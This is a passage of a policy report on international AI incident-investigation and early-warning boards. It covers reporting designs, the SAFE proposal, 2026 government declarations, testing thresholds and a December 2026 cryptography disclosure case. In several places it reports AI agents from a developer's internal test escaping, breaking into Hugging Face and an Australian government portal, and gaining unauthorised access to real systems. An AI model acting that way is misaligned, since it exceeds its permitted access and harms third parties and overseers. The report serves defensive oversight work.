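| How far the danger got | From a hidden flaw to actual harm | Near misses and actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for everyone else |
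| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulation | A quick warning, then a published report |

Whether a board aims for learning, accountability or both affects most of the other choices about its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both, because a company that expects to be fined for what it reports will report less. They suggest building separate systems. Ortega's agency would combine the two, since the people studying a developer's mistakes could also give that developer orders. Markey's board would only investigate, making it more like the NTSB and probably better at getting honest answers.

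Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of these reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed. AI incident reporting needs the same breadth, because the victim and the developer hold different evidence, as in the Hugging Face case.

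American bills differ on whether reporting should be compulsory. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner introduced, would let companies and researchers voluntarily send confidential reports to the standards agency NIST. The bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Act" would require leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Capitol Releases describes a bill under which developers would file a first report with the Commerce Department and add details as they learned more. This approach is sensible because developers could report an incident quickly, before anyone can explain it.

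### The industry's proposal

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE, which would look for recurring failures and publish tests and guidance. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. The foundation does not list OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models were involved in that summer's best-known incidents, as contributors.

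According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the coalition has more than 120 member organisations, and participants would have to preserve detailed records of what went wrong. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft gives them 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. Under this timetable, Australia would have heard from OpenAI in August if OpenAI had taken part and treated the agency as a customer.

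The foundation compares SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots report their own mistakes. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official and licensed pilot, once used that system after clipping restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction. He argued in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE lacks the independence that makes pilots trust the system. Pilots report to NASA, a public body that neither regulates them nor sells anything to them. Under SAFE, reports would go to an organisation built around its participants, with governments as "non-controlling observers" and no role for an international institution.

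Accascina wanted SAFE to keep reports confidential and make lessons public by default. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks, but it should not be the only judge of what is safe to publish. This seems right, since companies can easily mistake a danger to their reputation for a danger to the public.

A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots report partly because it gives them limited immunity, which lawmakers would be unlikely to offer AI companies after a summer in which AI agents escaped. Air traffic controllers can also see a plane stray whether or not the pilot reports it, while outsiders often can't see what happens inside an AI laboratory. Accascina answered that SAFE would at least create a common record. This is a modest defence, and Flores's point is a good reason to make reporting compulsory.

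### When the members are states

Markey's board would investigate attacks on US federal systems or critical infrastructure. It would not cover the break-in at the Australian portal, even though an American company's AI agents carried it out. A national board focuses on attacks against its own country, so the case for a multinational board is strongest when the victim and the developer are in different countries.

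Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the plane may each send a representative to see the evidence and comment on the draft report. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the victim's country would lead and the developer's country would take part. Australia would have run the inquiry into the portal, with an American representative helping to get OpenAI's records.

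A treaty would not by itself give the board power over a company in San Francisco. Each member would have to pass a law allowing its own authorities to collect evidence for the board. If the US stayed out, the other members would learn less, but still more than Australia learned from an email. They could examine the victim's systems and require companies to cooperate as a condition of selling AI services to their governments.

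The board also needs a rule for opening cases. If all members had to agree, any member could block an inquiry that might embarrass it. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the Security Council to end a joint investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, after the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for several of them. Letting any member that has suffered an attack open a case would be safer.

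Members will sometimes reject the findings anyway. When an EgyptAir plane crashed off Massachusetts in 1999, Egypt asked the NTSB to lead the investigation. The NTSB concluded that the co-pilot's actions had caused the crash, while Egyptian investigators blamed a possible mechanical fault. Both sides published their reasoning, so readers could compare it. A board of states should also aim to publish each side's reasoning when members disagree, since requiring every member to approve the text would produce reports with very little substance.

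### Five objections

Governments and companies will not want to show their secrets to foreigners. An AI company's logs may contain customers' private data and details of how its models work, and a victim's may contain state secrets. But a small team of investigators could read the records on the company's premises, without taking copies away, and publish only its conclusions. A board could start with unintended attacks, which are easier to investigate than espionage because the main evidence belongs to a company and there may be no intelligence source to protect.

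Fear of liability is harder to overcome. DHS's 2023 bill would have barred regulators and people suing a company from using what it gave the board voluntarily, but not evidence obtained by subpoena. Companies would therefore have had a reason to volunteer information early. The bill did not protect the underlying facts, however, so a victim who found them independently could still sue. That is fair to victims, but it leaves some legal risk in disclosure. A company that expects to escape detection might still keep quiet, so a board needs a compulsory first report with a penalty for concealment. Members would also have to adopt similar protections, or what a company told investigators in Canberra might be used against it in a Californian court.

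Investigations are slow, and AI is changing quickly. The Microsoft report came out about nine and a half months after the State Department detected the intrusion. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the tasks AI models can complete roughly quadruples in that time. The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant did not lead to new safety rules until 1980.

The best reply is that many causes are not specific to one model. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, and a company could do the same with any future model. The board could publish urgent advice after 30 days, as the SAFE proposal suggests for preliminary reports, and explain the full causes later.

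A member country may have to investigate itself, as Britain would have after AISI's July 2026 incident. AISI published its own account, but a board with British members would need someone else to lead such an inquiry. Investigators from an uninvolved country could lead it, while the British only supplied evidence and commented on the draft. The board's right to evidence would have to cover government laboratories, which DHS's proposed subpoenas would not.

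This arrangement would probably work for accidents but not for deliberate state operations. No government will open its cyber command's files to a board that includes its targets. The founding agreement should explicitly exclude deliberate operations, or members will spend years arguing over cases the board can't solve. An independent attribution body, if one is ever created, could investigate those cases.

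Finally, a detailed report could teach attackers, who might copy the exact method an agent used to escape from a test environment. But the most useful lessons are often the least dangerous to publish. Criminals gain little from reading that a company ignored an alarm, while other companies can check whether they would have ignored it too. The board could withhold working code and details of unrepaired flaws, share them confidentially with the people who can fix the flaws, and publish more once most users have installed the fix. As Accascina suggested, such exceptions should have a time limit and a reviewer.

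### Effects on the attacker's calculation

An investigation is most likely to affect $s$, the attacker's chance of success, because defenders everywhere can use the lessons. In the earlier example where AI cut the cost of an attack to 2, the attacker expected to gain 30 − 2 − 24 = 4. If a published report helped defenders lower $s$ from 0.3 to 0.25, the attacker would expect to lose 1, since 25 − 2 − 24 = −1. But an attacker who tried ten victims and faced retaliation only once would still expect to gain 10 × (25 − 2) − 24 = 206.

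The evidence that investigations lower $s$ is encouraging but indirect. Flying became much safer over the decades in which investigators studied crashes, though better engines, navigation and training helped too. Unlike the hazards aircraft face, hackers also change their methods when defenders learn from the last attack. Microsoft made real changes after the 2024 report, but nobody has shown how many break-ins those changes prevented, and three reports are too few to measure an effect.

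Raising $a$, the chance of correct attribution, from 0.5 to 0.6 would have a similar effect in the same example, making the result 30 − 2 − 28.8 = −0.8. The evidence that a board could achieve this is much weaker. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not set out to identify attackers, and its Salt Typhoon inquiry, which might have shown how much it could help with attribution, ended before producing anything. A board that avoids assigning blame also can't do much for attribution without damaging its main work, because companies and member states would tell it less if governments used its findings to choose whom to punish.

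For the same reason, the board would have little effect on the chance of a response ($r$) or the loss it inflicts ($L$). Allies who accept the same account of an attack might respond together more easily, but no past investigation of this kind provides good evidence of this.

For unintended attacks, the board would reduce accidents and the risk of retaliating against the wrong country. The compulsory first report would reduce that risk more than the investigation would. A government that suspects a foreign attack needs to hear within a day that the agents belong to a company's failed test, and a report nine months later would come too late to stop a mistaken response.

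## A board that tests models and warns states

A board could act earlier than an investigation, which starts after something has gone wrong. It could test models before release, warn its members about dangerous abilities or flaws, and convene governments when a model crosses an agreed threshold. Governments and companies proposed several such bodies in 2026, but by early December none of these proposals had led to a board that did all three.

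### What governments have signed

The plan closest to such a board appeared on 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government released a version with 21 countries the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither version listed France, the US, China, the UK, Japan or India.

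The signatories want mandatory testing before release by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and they ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

They demanded mandatory testing from companies, though only governments can mandate it. They did not define the thresholds or explain who would pay for the institution. They mentioned hacking only once, in reference to AI systems that had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", which fits the unintended attacks of that summer. They did not mention states or criminals who use AI to attack on purpose.

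A second group of governments met in Paris on 9 November at the invitation of President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The later text also added "verification" to the priorities the participants agreed were urgent.

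The Paris signatories went further than the September group on warning. They committed to rapid alert systems that build on existing cyber-security arrangements, and they saw value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and early signs of serious harm. They named misuse of AI for cyberattacks as a particular concern. But they did not agree to set up any new body, and promised only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

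*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considered the declaration too weak. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, which is a weakness for a warning system because two signatories could look at the same test result and disagree about whether it called for an alert.

In a smaller agreement three days later, the UK and Norway undertook to explore closer work on testing between their AI institutes, with help from their national cyber agencies. The agreement, set out in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations.

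| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | UK–Norway statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 countries and the European Commission on the first list | Nine countries and nine companies | Two countries |
| Testing | Mandatory before release | Common methods, with non-sensitive results published | Shared practice |
| Warning | Shared reports of serious incidents | Rapid alerts, including early signs of harm | Exchange of knowledge about risks |
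| Convening | When models cross thresholds | A possible "mechanism" | Regular contact between ministries |
| Cyberattacks | Only AI systems that broke into real networks | Misuse and serious incidents | Security testing |

At least 24 countries have signed the September or the November text, but the US has signed neither. At least eight of the ten members of the testing institutes' network have signed at least one of them, counting the European Commission as the EU.

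### Proposals from companies, China and the UN

OpenAI has suggested a US-led body that would include China. It would bring together the two governments whose companies build most frontier models, but OpenAI can't promise that either will agree.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, and three companies plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Companies are well placed to write tests because they have the models and can revise a test as soon as it becomes too easy. But a warning system must also tell hospitals when a particular model has crossed the threshold a standard sets, and an industry body has no obvious duty to tell a hospital in another country.

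China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China has presented the organisation largely as a way to spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries. This might appeal to governments without a testing institute, but American developers are unlikely to give the organisation their unreleased models.

The UN secretary-general also made an appeal in November 2026. A secretary-general can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention, which is useful for convening. But he has no access to models, so someone else would have to tell him about the threat.

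### Testing before release

A board could test unreleased models on simulated networks, much as AISI does now. It would add a threshold that its members had agreed on in advance, so that a given result always led to a warning.

Companies already set their own thresholds. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI called a model's hacking ability "critical" if, for example, it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached that threshold. It still planned a broad release soon, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided what to do when its model reached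 it.

A shared threshold would require more test runs than evaluators often do. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a hard simulated network, and testers run each model ten times. A model with a true success rate of 40% would still reach the threshold 37% of the time, setting off a false alarm. A model with a true rate of 60% would miss it 17% of the time. With 50 runs, these error rates drop to about 10% and 6%. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest takeover of the Zero Energy network cost an estimated $50, so 50 runs might cost a few thousand dollars, far less than a false alarm sent to 20 governments would.

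Even a well-run test can miss one of a model's abilities, because testers have days or weeks to find the best way to use the model while attackers have as long as they like. So even when a model scores low, the board should test it again after release and be slow to announce that it is safe.

Safety institutes already test models, but none has a duty to warn other countries about what it finds. The board could use these institutes as its laboratories, with one running the test and another repeating it, and keep only a small staff to receive results and send warnings. A new laboratory would compete for the same few experts and add one more place from which an agent could escape or a thief could steal a model.

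That staff would still need funding. Developers could pay a fee for each test, but an evaluator that depends on its customers may go easy on them, as the agencies that rated mortgage securities did before the 2008 financial crisis. Government contributions avoid this conflict, but the board could lose much of its funding if a large contributor left. The World Health Organization (WHO) had to cut jobs after the US announced in January 2025 that it would withdraw.

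### Thirty days before a release

The value of a warning depends on what its recipients can do in the time they have. In an invented scenario, an American developer plans to release a model on 31 March 2027. The model proves able to find unknown flaws in common remote-access software and exploit them without help.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The model crosses the board's threshold in the developer's own tests |
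| 2 March | The developer tells the board, and reports the flaws to the companies that make the software |
| 3–7 March | British testers repeat the test on the developer's premises |
| 8 March | The board warns all its members |
| 15 March | The members' governments meet |
| 31 March | The developer releases the model with restrictions |

The warning describes what the model can do, what kind of software is at risk, when the model is due for release and what members should do first. It leaves out the flaws themselves and how to find them. Members then have 23 days to act on the warning.

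The US would need the warning least, since the developer could already have told the US government. The US clearinghouse could help software makers decide which patches matter most, and CISA could make federal agencies install them within days. The US would still benefit if its allies patched at the same time, because American companies and forces use networks in those countries.

British officials could tell hospitals which remote-access systems to isolate. They would also know from their own testers what traces the model leaves when it attacks, so network monitors could look for those traces. In the EU, national authorities could alert operators of essential services, and the European Commission could ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model in the European market.

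Kenya would have fewer options. In 23 days, its tax office could disconnect old servers, check its backups and limit remote logins, but it could not rewrite its custom-built software. A warning would help Kenya much more if it came with supervised use of the model to check that software.

If the developer planned to publish the model as open weights, those 23 days would be the only protected time. Nobody can restrict the use of a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so the governments meeting on 15 March would have a much stronger reason to ask for a delay.

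The American executive order of June could disrupt this timetable, because a developer that used the full 30 days of early government access could not give British testers access until 31 March. Either an American team would have to repeat the test, or the board would have to send out the developer's result marked as unconfirmed. Sending an unconfirmed warning is better than sending none, provided that members learn to respond to it with modest precautions.

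A deadline tied to release also misses dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which such a deadline would not have covered. The duty to notify should start when a model crosses the threshold, even if the developer never intends to sell it.

### An adversary on the board

Suppose that one member runs hacking operations against the others. Its intelligence service learns from the 8 March warning that the ability exists, roughly which software to examine, and that its targets will soon be harder to break into. It could bring forward planned intrusions and leave hidden access before the patches arrive. It could also have its own AI developers examine the same software, or try to steal the model while only a few people are guarding it.

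The adversary could do some of this after 31 March anyway, when the developer announces the model. A bare warning therefore gives it a head start of at most 23 days, and gives every other member the same time to prepare. Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on who acts faster. A skilled hacking unit can start within days, while many hospitals take weeks to install a patch, so the board's advice should begin with measures that take hours, such as disconnecting a system that doesn't need to be online.

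Sharing the flaws themselves would be a much worse trade, and the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of members. If each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is 17% with nine members, 33% with 20 and 98% with all 193 members of the UN. The 2% is invented, and it would be far too low for a hostile member. The flaws should go only to those who can fix them, and the board should write its general warnings assuming they will leak.

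This mostly addresses the worry that a board would expose the secrets of companies and states. Members need to know that they should act and by when, but they don't need a copy of the model or an account of how it works.

### Convening governments

The WHO already has a procedure for deciding when a health event is an international concern. Under the International Health Regulations, a country's officials ask four questions about an outbreak, including whether its effects are serious and whether it is unusual or unexpected. If any two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO's director-general can then call a committee of experts to advise whether to declare an international emergency.

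An AI board could use a similar list:

- Can the model break into well-defended systems without a skilled person?
- Do many countries rely on the software it can attack?
- Will outsiders soon have this model, or one like it?
- Are the flaws it can find still unrepaired?

If two answers were yes, the governments would meet automatically, so no member could block a meeting about its own company. In the scenario, at least three answers would be yes.

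The WHO's experience also suggests that the meeting should not routinely respond to a reported model by banning it. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and many countries responded by banning travel from southern Africa. If reporting a model usually leads to a ban, developers and their governments will report late.

A meeting can be useful even if it bans nothing. Governments could agree on a single public message, ask the developer for a few more weeks, and decide whose defenders should get the model first. They could also tell likely attackers that they would respond together to any attack that used the new ability. In the earlier example where AI had made an attack profitable, raising the chance of a response from 0.4 to 0.47 was enough to deter it. But attackers would know that each government would have to decide for itself whether to carry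 out the threat.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

AI companies have already announced such findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

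Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can open it. It works only while a particular mathematical problem stays too hard to solve. For RSA, one of the main systems, that problem is finding the prime factors of a very large number, while many newer systems rely on a problem about elliptic curves. The companies did not name the affected systems, but Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his and other reactions.

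The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The new weaknesses don't affect the American standards for it. But governments and companies have to replace the old cryptography in a huge number of systems, which can take years.

Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Other people heard in stages:

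- On 2 December American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. They added that these did not present an "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported. The NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.
- Eight technology companies, including Apple and Google, issued a joint appeal for everyone to adopt it.
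- By 3 December British and Australian agencies had joined the call, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.
- On 5 December the two AI companies explained that the weaknesses were mathematical.

The joint statement names only the US government as having been told. The US may have told its closest allies before December, and Britain's quick confirmation suggests that it knew something. Cloudflare had also received a briefing, so at least one private company probably knew more than most governments.

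Should other states that rely on the same cryptography have been told earlier? The case for secrecy is stronger here than for an ordinary flaw, because no single company can issue a patch, and anyone who rediscovered the method could use it against systems that will take years to replace. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two other attacks in full. One weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in operation, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

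But a state can protect itself without the method, as long as it knows to replace its cryptography sooner than it had planned. Delay matters because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a test for this problem. Some messages will be exposed if the number of years they must stay secret, plus the number of years it will take to replace the cryptography, is greater than the number of years until someone can break the old system. A foreign ministry whose cables must stay secret for 10 years, and which needs 5 years to change its systems, will have some cables exposed if the old system is broken in less than 15 years. An adversary can store another month of cables for every month the ministry delays.

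The two companies also found the weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that someone else will find them too. They acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. To protect themselves, they now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now as they had expected. A ministry with fewer engineers that heard the news months later will probably finish well after them.

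So other states should have received a short confidential warning as soon as the US government confirmed the findings. It could have contained a new deadline and a list of systems to replace first, but not the mathematics. Some governments would probably have leaked it. But the leak would have revealed less than the companies published on 5 December, and governments were already recommending the same change because of quantum computers.

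This conclusion depends on the flaws being slow to exploit. If the companies had found a method that anyone could use within a day of hearing where to look, even a vague warning might have done more harm than good. They would then have been right to tell only the few people who could limit the damage.

One clear message might also have prevented some confusion. On 3 December, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Two days later, the companies confirmed that the cryptography had mathematical weaknesses. Both can be true, since a weakness may fall well short of a practical break, but a bank manager could hardly be expected to know that. The conflicting warnings rattled markets (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). A board with a published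 severity scale could have said on the first day that the problem was serious but slow-moving.

### With or without the US and China

A board without the US would lack the government that hears first about most frontier models. American companies could still take part, as some did in Paris. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks there, but the US, Google and Meta did not sign. Washington can also stop a company from keeping its promises to foreign governments. The administration cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June, and it had a say in what the companies disclosed about cryptography.

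The remaining members would have some leverage, because they could make notification a condition of selling advanced models in their markets. The European Commission signed the September call, and few developers would want to give up the EU market. Such a condition could secure reports about models that companies plan to sell there, but it would do little to secure reports about a model that a company keeps for internal use, or a discovery that the US government has asked it to keep quiet.

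A board without China would get no notice of Chinese models. That would be a serious gap, because Chinese developers often release their models as open weights. A warning before such a release could be more valuable than one about an American model whose developer can still restrict it.

Including both countries would bring in the adversary described above and run against current American policy. In November the US and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). While the US is organising its allies against China, it will not readily give China its test results.

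Rival states have agreed to warn each other about accidents before. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires states to give notice of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross a border. The Soviet Union, the US and China all joined it. The convention doesn't oblige them to share reactor designs or to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

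The comparison is imperfect because radiation harms whoever it reaches, while a state can benefit from a flaw in a rival's network. But rivals also share many weaknesses. China's standard for public-key cryptography, SM2, uses elliptic curves, so if Prince's advice is right, Chinese banks have the same problem as American ones.

The best compromise is to give different members different information. Every member, including the US and China, would receive bare warnings. A smaller group of states that trust one another would also share testers and detailed test results. China might object to second-class membership, but it would still hear about dangerous models weeks before their release, and it would have to give the others the same notice about its own.

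Members could check afterwards whether everyone had kept this promise. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any institute can test whether the model was over the threshold. A country that failed to report it could lose its place on the warning list. The check would miss hidden models, so the arrangement would work best for the open-weight releases that worry defenders most.

The G20 would be a natural place to propose it, since both the US and China are members. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. An agreement limited to bare warnings would require less than the September call does, because neither the US nor China would have to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory.
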